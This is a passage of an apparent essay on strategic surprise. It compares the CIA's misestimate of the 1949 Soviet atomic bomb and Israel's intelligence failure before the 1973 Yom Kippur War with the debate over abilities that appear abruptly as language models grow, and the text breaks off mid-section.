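The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb on August 29, 1949, at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. Nobody in Washington doubted that such a bomb would work, since the United States had dropped two on Japan in 1945, and few doubted that the Soviets would eventually build one. American forecasts were wrong only about the date, which makes the test a surprise of timing in Langan Riekhof and Lin's scheme. The Soviet project took years of mining, construction and chemistry, which American analysts tried to follow throughout.

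### The estimates

The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) was responsible for the US government's best estimate of when the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) collects the agency's estimates from 1946 onwards. The best known, *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, went to President Truman on July 6, 1948. A joint committee of the CIA, the armed services, the State Department and the Atomic Energy Commission produced the estimate that was current in the summer of 1949.

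| Estimate | Earliest date for a Soviet bomb | Likeliest date |
|---|---|---|
| October 31, 1946 | 1950 | "at some time between 1950 and 1953" |
| December 15, 1947 | "almost certain they cannot produce one before 1951" | "doubtful" before 1953; no probable date |
| July 6, 1948 | mid-1950, "the earliest date by which it is remotely possible" | "the most probable date is believed to be mid-1953" |
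| July 1, 1949 | mid-1950 as the earliest possible date, or mid-1951 if the Soviets used only heavy-water reactors | mid-1953 as the "most probable date" |

The CIA repeated the mid-1953 date on August 24, five days before the test. According to Burr (2009), who edited the declassified documents for the National Security Archive, CIA analysts gave the same date on September 20, when the Air Force already had radioactive debris from the explosion.

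Accounts disagree about the size of the error. Langan Riekhof and Lin put it at five years or more, while Houghton (2013), in *The Principal Uncertainty*, puts it at almost four. Roscoe Hillenkoetter, the CIA's director, told a congressional committee in October 1949 that he had been wrong by a "few months". According to the documents, the bomb came about three years and ten months before the most probable date and ten months before the earliest possible one. Houghton is therefore right about the main forecast, and Hillenkoetter's "few months" understates the error even when measured from the earliest possible date. Langan Riekhof and Lin may have measured the five years from the 1948 memorandum they cite to the date it contains, instead of measuring from the bomb test.

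The Soviets tested their bomb ten months before even the cautious date in the July 1949 estimate. That gap matters too, because military planners relied on these figures. In a note on the estimate, R. Gordon Arneson of the State Department explained that the planners "place a premium on being safe".

### How the error arose

The analysts started with the uranium supply because they thought they could measure it. According to the historian Michael Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?*, General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, controlled 97% of the world's known uranium. Soviet ore was poor, often only 1–2% uranium, while the best American-controlled ore was at least half uranium. Prewar geological surveys of the Soviet Union showed no sign of large additional deposits there. The CIA concluded that a uranium shortage would hold the Soviets back for years. The shortage was real,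 but by 1946 the Soviets were mining usable deposits in the Urals that Western analysts did not know about.

Evidence against the uranium figures appeared as early as December 1946, when a chemical engineer reported that a plant at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, had begun to make very pure calcium, which chemists can use to separate uranium metal from its ore. Within weeks the plant was shipping 30 tons a month by rail, while the whole United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. So much calcium of that purity had no non-nuclear use. Analysts calculated that it could yield up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month, and in June 1947 they wrote that it seemed to point to two large plutonium reactors. They then dismissed the idea because a project of that size would need more ore than they estimated the Soviets had in the ground.

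A year later the CIA accepted that its figures for Soviet ore had been too low. It raised its forecast of how many bombs the Soviets could have by 1955, but still considered 1953 the most likely year for the first one.

Where the analysts had no evidence, they used the American timetable. In June 1947 they believed that the Soviets had at most a small pilot reactor, like the one American scientists first ran in December 1942. The Americans tested a bomb 31 months after that. Adding 31 months to June 1947 gives January 1950, which the analysts called "the absolute lower limit" for a Soviet bomb. This crude estimate was only four months late, but they meant it as the worst case, and their main forecast remained far later.

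The American timetable was a poor guide to how long the Soviets would need, because they did not have to repeat the whole American effort. They knew that a bomb would work, and they had the help of captured German specialists and an official American account of the project, published in 1945. That year Time magazine quoted a prediction that other countries would need only two to five years to build a bomb, since they could follow the published routes.

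The Soviets also had spies inside the Manhattan Project. American estimates made no allowance for this, and as late as July 1950 the CIA did not believe that the Soviets had gained anything from it. Burr writes that espionage saved them a year or two. Without it, the bomb would have come in 1950 or 1951, still roughly two to three years before the CIA's most probable date. Espionage therefore explains a good part of the error, but at most about half.

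Groves expected industry to be the main obstacle. War on the Rocks reports that American industrialists encouraged this view. One thought the Soviets would need at least ten years to build a plant like the American one that used millions of fine barriers to produce bomb fuel. In 1948 Groves wrote that the Soviets could not make a bomb in under a decade even if they had received complete blueprints at the end of the war. However, the first Soviet bomb used plutonium, which is made in reactors, so it did not depend on such a plant. Gordin adds that Groves had judged what the Soviet economy could do under normal conditions. Stalin, however, could strip factories from Eastern Europe and starve the civilian economy to feed the project.

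### Collection or analysis?

American intelligence had very little direct information. Gordin writes that it had no agents in the Soviet Union, and Soviet physicists had stopped publishing on atomic energy when the Second World War began. The CIA traced German scientists partly through their letters home. Houghton argues that the Americans made this worse. During the war Groves had run a single organisation that correctly found the German bomb project to be far behind. After 1945 the government dismantled it and scattered its work among several agencies, assuming there was plenty of time to rebuild, and this mistaken forecast helped to delay the intelligence work that could have corrected it.

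Houghton blames every stage of the process, from collecting information to presenting it to policymakers. Willard Machle, the CIA's head of scientific intelligence, mainly blamed the analysis. In September 1949 he complained of an "almost total failure" and traced it to uranium estimates based on old geological information. The decisive calcium evidence supports his view, because someone had collected it and the analysts had discounted it. The Soviet bomb also received little attention, as Berlin and the Italian elections seemed more urgent. Steury counts about 80 estimates from the responsible CIA office between 1946 and 1949, none of them devoted to the bomb.

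In July 1949, eight weeks before the Soviets tested a plutonium bomb, US intelligence missed one more chance to anticipate it. Arneson wrote that the July estimate was the first in which "positive reliable intelligence" supported what had been educated guesses. The new evidence included a completed Soviet chemical plant that appeared to be for extracting plutonium. Arneson acknowledged that the Soviets might have built the plant before they had any plutonium to extract, as the Americans had done during the war.

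### Who came closer

Several forecasts were closer than the CIA's. The physicist Leo Szilard told Congress in October 1945 that the Soviets might need six years, and Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz wrote in 1946 that five would be enough, both of which point to 1951. British intelligence expected a bomb by January 1951, though it also relied on the supposed uranium shortage. The closest forecast came from the chemist Irving Langmuir, who had visited the Soviet Union and, according to Time's *World War III Preview* (1946), thought the Soviets might build a bomb in three years.

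Air Force intelligence concurred in the July 1948 memorandum, and its files contain the joint estimate of July 1949, which gives the same dates. Whatever some of its officers believed, the Air Force did not formally dissent on either occasion. This complicates its reputation for having predicted the date of the Soviet bomb correctly, which Marginal Revolution's *Estimating when the Soviets could produce a nuclear weapon* (2010) repeats from Gordin's book on the subject.

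A policymaker in 1948 would have struggled to pick the right forecaster. Predictions of when the Soviets would have a bomb ran from two years to never, and Groves, who knew more secrets than anyone else, was among the most sceptical. Gordin finds that people with more access to secret information tended to expect a longer wait. The Air Force also had a motive to predict an early date, because it would deliver American bombs, and the Navy had a motive to predict a late one, because it feared becoming obsolete. Even the physicists were partly lucky. They were right that the science would be easy, but the Soviets' delays came from the industrial problems that worried Groves.

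Many forecasters eventually settled on "five years", but they reached that number through quite different lines of reasoning. People gave it in 1945 and were still giving it years later, and they seldom specified whether they meant a working reactor, a first test or a stockpile.

### Detection and response

The United States learned of the test quickly because some officials had wanted a way to detect one regardless of the forecasts. In September 1947 General Dwight Eisenhower, then the Army's chief of staff, ordered the air forces to build a system that could detect atomic explosions anywhere in the world. By 1949 weather planes were carrying paper filters across the North Pacific to catch radioactive dust.

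Northrup and Rock described the detection in the CIA's journal in 1966. On September 3, a filter flown for three hours at 18,000 feet between Japan and Alaska gave 85 counts a minute on a radiation counter, above the alert threshold of 50. All 111 earlier alerts had had natural causes, and a chart from the previous day's briefing, still on display in the Washington analysis centre, showed 1953 as the most likely year for a Soviet bomb. The staff sent out more planes anyway, and within two weeks 92 special flights had brought back more than 500 radioactive samples. Laboratories identified the remains of a plutonium bomb.

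The programme nearly lost its research money during those same weeks. A Defense Department board had already cut an initial $30 million request to $6 million, and by September 16 it had ordered further spending on the research to stop. The board's chairman withdrew the order when he heard what the planes had found.

Truman announced the test on September 23. In late October the General Advisory Committee (1949), the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers, met to consider whether the country was doing enough for its security, and advised against an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb. Truman decided in January 1950 to go ahead. Langan Riekhof and Lin count the Soviet test as one of several influences on that programme, which seems right because American scientists had been discussing such a weapon since the war. The test also helped prompt NSC 68, a government report of April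 1950 that called for a massive increase in military spending. Burr adds that the test made Stalin more willing to support North Korea's invasion of the South.

The Soviet bomb was clearly a strategic surprise. Gordin writes that American choices about diplomacy, deployments and demobilisation depended on how long the atomic monopoly would last, and a major response followed when it ended early.

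### What carries over to AI

The Soviet bomb project had no feedback loop in which the technology produced better bomb designers and so sped up the work. The first report of the Bitterfeld calcium came 32 months before the test, but the response took longer than that because analysts noticed the sign and didn't believe it. This weakens the assumption that a government will keep up with a rival as long as the rival moves at human speed.

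AI models already on the market are easier to observe than the Soviet bomb project was, because companies sell access to them and publish test results, whereas Stalin's police state was hiding a military secret. The contrast is weaker for models that a company keeps internal, and Gordin compares today's corporate secrecy with the military secrecy of the 1940s. He also considers the atomic forecast much easier than forecasting AI. The Americans had one rival to watch and already knew how to build a bomb, while people who forecast human-level AI often disagree about what would count as having it.

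The analogy is weakest for detection. An atomic test happens on one day and leaves dust that a plane can collect, so within weeks the Americans had proof that their forecast was wrong. AI improves gradually, and a company can train a powerful model without leaving similar physical evidence for outsiders to collect. But each model a rival releases gives outsiders a chance to correct their estimates, which American analysts never had before August 1949. An error of nearly four years might therefore be harder to sustain in AI, at least about a rival that publishes its work.

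The Soviet Union was also catching up with a weapon the United States already had. This makes the 1949 case closer to the American underestimate of DeepSeek in January 2025 than to the appearance of an ability nobody has seen before.

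## The Yom Kippur War, October 1973

At about two in the afternoon on October 6, 1973, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel together. Egyptian troops crossed the Suez Canal into Sinai and Syrian tanks drove into the Golan Heights, both of which Israel had captured in 1967. It was Yom Kippur, the holiest day of the Jewish year, and the reservists who made up most of Israel's army were at home. Israel recovered and finished the war with forces near Damascus and across the Canal, but it lost 2,688 soldiers, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Reopened Yom Kippur War archive reveals new docs*. Israel had watched both armies gather for weeks and had a source close to Egypt's president, whereas American analysts in 1949 had known little about the Soviet bomb project.

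### The Concept

Israel kept only a small regular army on its borders, so its defence plans depended on calling up the reserves in time. Major General Eli Zeira, the head of Military Intelligence, had promised enough warning to call them up. The Agranat Commission (1974), Israel's official inquiry, found that he had no grounds for such an absolute promise and that the army had built its plans on it anyway.

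Zeira's confidence came from a theory that Israelis call "the Concept". It held that Egypt would not start a war until it had enough air power to strike deep inside Israel, especially at the main airfields, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. As long as Egypt lacked the aircraft, analysts could treat almost any Egyptian troop movement as harmless.

The theory passed an early test in late 1972, when the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, reported that President Anwar Sadat had ordered his army to open fire at the end of December. The Israel State Archives' *December 1972* describes a meeting in which Zeira put the chance of an Egyptian attempt to cross the Canal at "close to zero". Prime Minister Golda Meir was less sure, telling her ministers, "It isn't logical, it shouldn't happen, but it might." Sadat did not attack, and the ceasefire held.

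### The false alarm of spring 1973

New warnings came in April. Transcripts in The Jerusalem Post's *IDF releases Yom Kippur War archives* show that Zeira told Meir and other ministers on April 24 that Egypt and Syria might go to war within a month. Defence Minister Moshe Dayan and the army's chief of staff, David Elazar, began preparations under the name Blue-White. Zeira doubted that war was coming, and when none came, he looked right. Betts (1978) reports in *Analysis, War, and Decision* that Elazar lost credibility and complained that he could no longer argue effectively against the intelligence officers.

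Zeira later used an analogy of two parrots to explain the problem, in a passage the scholar Azar Gat quotes in *Strategic Surprise—Always?* (2024). A red parrot predicts war every day and a blue one predicts peace. Zeira asks which you would believe after thousands of days on which the blue parrot has always been right.

The reasoning is sound up to a point. Suppose, using invented numbers, that war breaks out in 2% of months, and that armies mass on the border before 90% of wars but also in 10% of peaceful months. A build-up then means a 16% chance of war. After several false alarms, an analyst might decide that armies mass in 30% of peaceful months, and the same build-up would then mean only a 6% chance.

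But the parrot analogy leaves out the harm a wrong decision can do. If a surprise attack does a hundred times as much harm as a needless call-up, and a call-up would prevent that harm, then calling up the reserves is worthwhile whenever the probability of war is above 1%. A 6% chance would be more than enough, although Israel would have to mobilise nearly four times a year. The analogy also makes every alarm look alike. Suppose a rarer sign, such as an ally evacuating its citizens, appears before half of all wars but in only 1% of peaceful months. That sign would raise the chance of war to about 50%, no matter how many ordinary build-ups had ended without war.

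It's also hard to tell whether an alarm was false. Betts cites the historian Avi Shlaim's argument that a correct warning will look like a mistake if the attacker calls off the attack because he has lost the advantage of surprise. Many Israelis believed that their preparations had deterred an attack in May 1973. *The Collapse of the Israeli Intelligence's Conception* (2013) rejects this, using Egyptian memoirs and the minutes of Israeli meetings. According to that study, Israeli leaders had not thought war was imminent and had called up reservists for the Independence Day parade.

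The same study finds that the Concept's own condition for war was met in April 1973, when Libyan Mirage and Iraqi Hunter aircraft reached Egypt. The government told the army to be ready by the end of the summer. Yet in a September assessment quoted in JNS's *Golda Meir the civilian who exposed Israel's lack of preparedness*, Military Intelligence still attributed the absence of war mainly to the Arabs' doubts about their air forces. The quiet spring had apparently strengthened confidence in the Concept, even though the arrival of the aircraft should have weakened it.

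### The last two weeks

On September 24 the general commanding the northern front, Yitzhak Hoffi, reported that Syrian armour was massing near the Golan at an unprecedented rate, along with anti-aircraft missile batteries. Israel had shot down 12 Syrian aircraft on September 13, so Military Intelligence presumed that Syria feared an Israeli attack and was deploying to defend itself. Analysts took the Egyptian build-up along the Canal for an exercise, since Egypt had held similar ones for years. King Hussein of Jordan had also given a warning, but Ynetnews writes that an October 3 assessment that war was improbable overrode it.

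Each explanation was plausible on its own, but accepting them together meant believing that two allied armies were massing on Israel's borders at the same time for separate, harmless reasons.

Then the Soviet Union began flying the families of its personnel out of Egypt and Syria, which was much harder to explain as an exercise. The commission later told Zeira that he had failed to disclose this intelligence fully, The Jerusalem Post reports. According to The Times of Israel's *Mossad head warned*, generals noted on October 5 that both armies could attack at very short notice, but Zeira called the odds of a coordinated attack "lower than low". That day's written estimate listed the warning signs and still concluded that war was improbable. Five of the research division's six senior analysts on Egypt and Syria thought war highly likely or certain, but the leaders who read the estimate did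 not know that.

That night the head of the Mossad, Zvi Zamir, met Ashraf Marwan, a confidant of Sadat, in London. Marwan told him there was a "99 percent" chance that Egypt and Syria would attack the next day, towards evening. He also said the Egyptians were surprised that Israel had not responded to their preparations, according to Zamir's report in the Israel State Archives' *The fateful telegram to Yisrael Lior*.

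Meir's military secretary woke her with the news at 3:50 a.m. Four hours later her advisers were still arguing about what to do, as the Israel State Archives' *War with Egypt and Syria breaks out* recounts. Elazar wanted a broad mobilisation and a pre-emptive air strike, while Dayan wanted a partial mobilisation and no strike. Meir sided with Elazar on mobilising the reserves but rejected the strike, because she expected to need American help and did not want Israel to look like the aggressor. The army expected the attack at six in the evening, and Meir said "So they did surprise us, after all" when it came four hours earlier, during a cabinet meeting.

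### The Agranat Commission

Public anger forced the government to appoint a commission under Chief Justice Shimon Agranat. It held 140 sessions that winter and heard 58 witnesses, according to the Israel State Archives' *The Demand to Investigate the Yom Kippur War*. In its partial report of April 1974, the commission blamed the intelligence failure on "obdurate adherence" to the Concept, on Zeira's promise of warning, and on the misreading of many reports in the final days.

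The commission also criticised the army, which had trusted Zeira's promise so completely that it had no detailed plan for holding both fronts with regular troops alone. It found that Elazar should have recommended a partial mobilisation at the start of that week, and an extensive one by the morning of October 5, even though the enemy's intentions were still unclear. This is essentially the argument about costs, since he did not need to be sure of war to prepare for it.

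The report recommended removing Zeira, his head of research and Elazar. It cleared Dayan of direct personal responsibility and praised Meir's decision to mobilise. Elazar protested that the commission had not judged him and Dayan by the same criteria. Meir resigned soon afterwards. The commission objected that a single organisation assessed all the intelligence ministers received. Dayan testified that he had never heard an estimate that disputed Zeira's, according to The Times of Israel's *New Yom Kippur War testimony details the failures*. One commission member, Yigael Yadin, wanted the Mossad and the Foreign Ministry to have research staffs that could give second opinions, according to Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Revisionist View of the Intelligence Failure of the Yom Kippur War*.

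The war was a strategic surprise. Israel had assumed it would have enough warning to call up its reserves, but it was wrong. Its response included a full mobilisation and a review of its whole intelligence system.

The Concept explains only part of the surprise. *Perception, Misperception and Surprise in the Yom Kippur War* (Ben-Zvi, 1995) uses the declassified commission report to argue that Israeli leaders misjudged Arab capabilities more than Arab intentions. Dayan was worried about the Golan from late September. *Forty-Five Years Since the Yom Kippur War* (Shmuel Even, 2019) shows that Elazar put the regular army on high alert on October 5 despite Zeira's estimate, but that he and Dayan overrated its ability to hold until the reserves arrived.

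Some of the preparation worked. Israel had raised the number of tanks on the Golan from 77 to 177 before the attack. Gat thinks this reinforcement saved the Golan, together with a reserve brigade that had moved to a forward camp during the Blue-White alert that spring. The "false" alarm therefore had some value. Ikani argues in *Beyond the Binary* that warning succeeds or fails by degrees, and 1973 is a good example.

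### Familiar missiles, unfamiliar use

Israel's leaders overrated their forces partly because they had not thought through what Egypt could do with missiles. Soviet-made anti-aircraft batteries had stood in dense rows near the Canal since the fighting of 1969–70. Dayan remarked in December 1972 that the batteries had improved and that Israel would lose planes and pilots if it attacked from the air. But the air force still expected to be able to help repel an Egyptian offensive, according to The Algemeiner's *The Yom Kippur War* (2020).

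Zamir's telegram describes how Egypt meant to use these missiles. Its troops would cross the Canal under their protection, take a strip about 10 kilometres deep and try to hold it. For such a limited war, Egypt only had to keep Israeli aircraft away from the strip, not destroy Israel's air force on the ground. Missiles could do this, so they were a substitute for the better aircraft that the Concept had assumed Egypt needed.

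Egyptian infantry also used large numbers of Saggers, portable Soviet-made guided missiles, against Israeli tanks that often counter-attacked without enough infantry or artillery. Doran's *Hidden Calculation Behind Yom Kippur War* cites Ariel Sharon's description of confused Israeli soldiers retreating from overwhelming firepower. Elazar maintained after the war that the army had known how to deal with the new weapons.

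None of this required a technological leap by Egypt, which had received its missiles from the Soviet Union. In Langan Riekhof and Lin's scheme, it was a surprise of application. Shlaim (1976), in *Failures in National Intelligence Estimates*, writes that the method, place and timing of the attack all surprised Israel. The missiles greatly increased Israel's losses in the opening days. They also help explain why the attack was unexpected, since analysts who judged Egypt's readiness by its aircraft were using the wrong measure.

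### Why warnings fail

The standard explanation of such failures comes from the historian Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 book *Pearl Harbor*. It distinguishes signals, the evidence that points to the coming attack, from noise, the mass of evidence that points elsewhere. The two are very hard to tell apart before an attack, though easy afterwards. Before the Japanese attack in 1941, several American agencies each held some of the signals, but nobody put them together.

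Israel had much less of that problem, because nearly everything went to one organisation. Noise explains more of the surprise, because analysts had seen Egypt hold earlier exercises and had come to see the next one as routine. The Concept is also a good example of the "poverty of expectations" that the foreword to Wohlstetter's book warns of, in which people watch for familiar dangers instead of likely ones.

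The political scientist Richard Betts argues in *Surprise Attack* that intelligence services usually do warn of attacks, and that surprise attacks succeed because political leaders disbelieve the warnings. October 1973 fits this only partly, since the chief sceptic was the head of the intelligence service and the politicians were more worried than he was. Betts describes the Israeli case more exactly in his 1978 article, where he says officials disregarded warning signs because the signs contradicted the finished estimate. He doubts that reform can prevent such failures, and argues that planning for the worst case or appointing a devil's advocate may solve one problem but create others.

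Michael Handel argued in *The Yom Kippur War and the Inevitability of Surprise* (1977) that collecting more information does not necessarily bring better warning, because every new source can add noise as well as signals, and the enemy can plant some of the noise. Handel also described a paradox of risk: the riskier an attack is, the less the victim expects it, which makes it less risky to attempt. An attack by a weaker country looks irrational, so the stronger country does not prepare, and the attack has a better chance of succeeding. Even Marwan, when Zamir asked him about the logic of going to war, replied that it made no sense. James Wirtz applies Handel's paradox to Hamas in *Michael Handel, October 7 and the Theory of Surprise*.

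Brenner (2025) expects much of this to persist even when analysts use AI in intelligence work. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise*, he argues that AI should improve short-term political forecasts, but that analysts will still lack data, face deception and misunderstand the data they have.

Gat makes the strongest claim that surprise is inevitable. He lists 13 attempts in the 20th century to open a war by surprise and finds that all succeeded. One objection is that an attacker who sees an alert opponent can call off the attack, which then never enters the list. Gat thinks this objection is weak, but Zamir's telegram supports it. Marwan suggested that Israel might prevent the war by broadcasting what it knew of the plan. If Israel had done so and Sadat had backed down, 1973 would probably be missing from Gat's list.

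### Could Israel have avoided it?

Some scholars think such failures are avoidable. Uri Bar-Joseph, an Israeli political scientist, blames particular people in *The Watchman Fell Asleep* (2005), above all Zeira. He writes that Zeira did not activate special listening devices in Egypt when they were needed and let his superiors believe they were working. The commission had also criticised Zeira for not using additional measures that might have revealed important information. If Bar-Joseph is right, a different intelligence chief might well have given Israel several days' warning.

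In *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013), the American intelligence scholar Erik Dahl compares successful surprise attacks with attacks that the authorities prevented. He concludes that general warnings seldom lead to action, and that prevention usually requires precise intelligence about a particular attack and leaders who are willing to listen. Marwan's message fits this conclusion very well, since months of general warnings had achieved little and one message with a date led to full mobilisation within hours.

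Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine shows why Dahl needs both conditions. American intelligence announced a date beforehand that was wrong by only two days, but the Ukrainian authorities still believed Russia was bluffing.

Bar-Joseph and Betts disagree less than they seem to. Removing one culprit can be enough to prevent a particular failure, but a country that faces threats for decades will still be surprised sooner or later.

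Israel was surprised again on October 7, 2023, when Hamas attacked from Gaza, killed about 1,200 people and took more than 250 hostages. Wirtz cites reports that Israeli intelligence had obtained the invasion plan, code-named "Jericho Wall", at least a year earlier. In July 2023 an analyst warned that Hamas was training to carry out parts of it, but officers thought the plan was beyond Hamas's abilities. The Israeli military's inquiry, published in February 2025, found that commanders had believed Hamas did not want a full-scale war and had not treated a large ground invasion as a realistic threat.

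In 2023, after fifty years of studying the 1973 failure, Israel again dismissed an attack because it seemed irrational. The second failure was worse in one respect, because in 1973 Israel had at least reinforced the Golan and received a precise warning hours before the attack. In 2023 it had no source among the attackers, Gat writes, and it did not even put the border troops on their standard dawn alert. But the visible signs were also weaker, because the attackers were lightly armed and did not need weeks to gather tanks at the border.

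### The Concept and the necessity claim

Israel had twelve days of warning, counting from Hoffi's report on September 24. According to the Agranat Commission, the reserves mobilised at unprecedented speed once Meir gave the order. Israel therefore spent most of its response time coming to believe the signs. An institution can be surprised by something it is watching closely, even when its adversary has made no technological leap.

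The lesson for AI is limited, because Sadat was hiding his intentions, whereas a company that releases a new model usually wants attention. The effect of false alarms applies to AI more directly. If someone predicts an AI danger for a certain year and it does not arrive, officials may discount the next warning, even if the forecaster was wrong only about the date.

The Concept also has the same form as the claim that AI can cause strategic surprise only through recursive self-improvement. In both, nothing serious can happen until one condition is met, so an observer who accepts the claim can relax until then. This similarity does not make the claim about AI false. But Egypt found another way to do what the aircraft were supposed to do, so a government waiting for recursive self-improvement should ask what else could have the same effect. It should also keep checking whether the condition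 has been met, since Israeli analysts were still citing Egypt's weakness in the air months after the Mirages arrived.

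## Abilities that appeared with scale, 2020 to 2025

In the early 2020s, developers of language models could forecast the next model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, very well. But these forecasts were little help in predicting which tasks the model would be able to do. Israeli analysts had a similar problem in 1973, when they tracked Egypt's aircraft closely but overlooked what its missiles could do.

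*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022), a paper from Anthropic, describes how particular abilities can appear abruptly even though overall performance improves predictably. When a developer increases computing power, data and model size together, loss (the model's average prediction error) falls along a simple curve, with only tiny deviations over several orders of magnitude. Performance on any one task can change quickly without moving the average much, because each task is a tiny part of what a model does. The paper compares this to the weather, where a season's average is easier to predict than a single day.

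They also thought that being able to predict the loss encourages companies to build models whose abilities they can't predict. A company that can calculate how far the loss will fall can justify the cost of a bigger model, and may then release it without knowing most of what it can do.

### GPT-3 learns to add

The first well-documented cases came from GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). Its largest version had 175 billion parameters. The main finding was that GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt, with no further training. On one kind of scrambled-word puzzle, it got 3.7% right with instructions alone, 21.7% with one worked example and 37.9% with several. On another kind, it got less than 1% right in all three conditions.

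OpenAI tested GPT-3 on ten sets of simple arithmetic problems in ordinary English, although nobody had trained it specifically for arithmetic. Ganguli and colleagues report that versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time. The 13-billion-parameter version was correct 8% of the time, and the largest version 80%. A plot of only the small versions' scores would have shown a flat line near zero.

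Other companies' models behaved similarly. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, versions of DeepMind's Gopher with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30% (guessing gives 25%). The full model, with 280 billion parameters, scored 60%. A family of Google models that write programs made very small gains over a hundredfold increase in size, but the next doubling raised the share of programs that solved the assigned problem from 6% to 13%.

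The scrambled-word scores show that a model's performance can also depend on the prompt. Ganguli and colleagues give the example of AI Dungeon, a fantasy role-playing game that ran on GPT-3. Players found inputs that made the game discuss any topic, which gave them general access to GPT-3. This was an overhang, because the model already had these abilities and players only needed the right input to use them.

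### The list of 2022

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, gave the phenomenon its usual name and definition. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On a graph, the score stays at about the level of guessing until the model reaches some critical size, and then rises well above it. They showed eight such graphs, from five families of models, and listed the size at which each ability first appeared. Some of their examples:

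| Ability | Model | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion |
| Recognising toxic comments | Gopher | 7.1 billion |
| Answering trick questions truthfully | Gopher | 280 billion |
| MMLU exam questions (different sets of subjects) | Chinchilla, GPT-3, Gopher | 70, 175 and 280 billion |
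| Telling which sense of a word a sentence uses | PaLM | 540 billion |
| Solving maths word problems better with chain of thought | LaMDA | 68 billion |

These model sizes are out of date, and they were never fixed properties of the abilities. Wei and colleagues warned that better data could lower them. DeepMind trained Chinchilla with about the same computing power as Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and far more text, and Chinchilla passed the MMLU threshold.

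The word-sense test is the most useful case here because the people who knew GPT-3 best wrote down beforehand what they thought the obstacle might be, and they were wrong. GPT-3 did no better than guessing on the test when shown one example. Its developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be to blame, and proposed training a different design at a similar size. Google later built PaLM without that change but at a larger size, and the largest version clearly did better than guessing.

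Wei and colleagues wrote that emergent abilities "cannot be predicted" by extrapolating from smaller models. That follows only if forecasters extrapolate nothing but test scores. On six tasks where small models scored no better than chance, Wei and colleagues themselves found that the loss on the correct answers was already improving. They accepted that all-or-nothing scoring could hide gradual gains, but they did not think this explained everything, and their loss analysis did not let them predict the model size at which an ability would appear.

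### Whether the jump is in the model or in the test

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) of Stanford University argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that a model can improve steadily while the researcher's choice of measure makes the improvement look sudden.

Suppose a correct answer is L tokens long and the model gets each token right with probability p. If the errors are independent, the whole answer is right with probability p^L. With ten tokens, the numbers are:

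| Accuracy per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Whole answer right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.60 | 4 | 0.6% |
| 0.70 | 3 | 2.8% |
| 0.80 | 2 | 10.7% |
| 0.90 | 1 | 34.9% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 59.9% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90.4% |

Raising the accuracy per token from 0.80 to 0.95 lifts the score from about 11% to about 60%. The number of wrong tokens falls steadily down the table, but the score in the last column stays near zero for a long time before rising sharply. Small tests exaggerate the effect. At 0.50 per token, the model gets about one answer in a thousand right, so a test of 100 questions would give a score of exactly zero about nine times out of ten.

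Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that real errors are not independent, so the formula is only an approximation. They tested the idea on GPT-3 and related models with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they scored whole answers, they saw the familiar jump in accuracy as models got larger. When they counted wrong tokens in the same outputs, the improvement was gradual. With a larger set of questions, even the smallest models did better than chance on whole answers.

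"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92% of the emergent abilities that Wei had listed on BIG-Bench appeared under just two measures. One gives credit only for an exact match, and the other only when the model ranks the correct option first. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the tests use those measures, since popular measures will account for many cases anyway. The paper's results for Google's LaMDA are better evidence. On tasks where LaMDA's performance had seemed to jump, the jumps disappeared when the paper scored the probability the model gave to each option.

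Some of the publicity went further than the paper. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI reported that the worry about unpredictable abilities could perhaps be put "to bed". The paper claims only that the reported emergent abilities may well be illusions, and explicitly leaves open whether language models can have such abilities. Quanta Magazine noted that other scientists did not think the work had fully dispelled the idea of emergent abilities.

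### When partial credit is worthless

Even if Schaeffer and colleagues' arithmetic is right, the measure people care about in many practical and policy settings may be all-or-nothing, as Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) point out in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*. The cyberattack that needs twenty successful steps in a row is an example. For such tasks, the last column of the table is the relevant one, so gradual improvement can 

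have an abrupt effect.

I think this reply is right about effects, but the Stanford argument still matters for warning. A developer who counts wrong tokens can see the improvement coming from the first rows of the table, while a ministry that reads only the published scores sees almost no improvement until the model is close to useful. Whether the ability comes as a surprise therefore depends on who has access to the finer measurements. Schaeffer and colleagues also lacked access, and could not re-score several families of models because the outputs were not public.

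Another answer is that some jumps remain when the measure changes. Snell and colleagues scored models on MMLU and a test of common sense by the probability they gave to the correct answer, and performance still stayed flat before turning upwards. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) found that some abilities appear only once a model's loss falls below a certain level, whether or not the measure is continuous. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, concludes that the choice of measure explains only some of the reported cases, and that it is an open question which jumps in behaviour reflect a real change in the model's internal mechanisms.

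### Luck

Both sides of this dispute usually looked at one training run per model size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, asked how repeating the same run with a different random seed would change the result. The seed is the number that sets the model's starting values and the order of its data.

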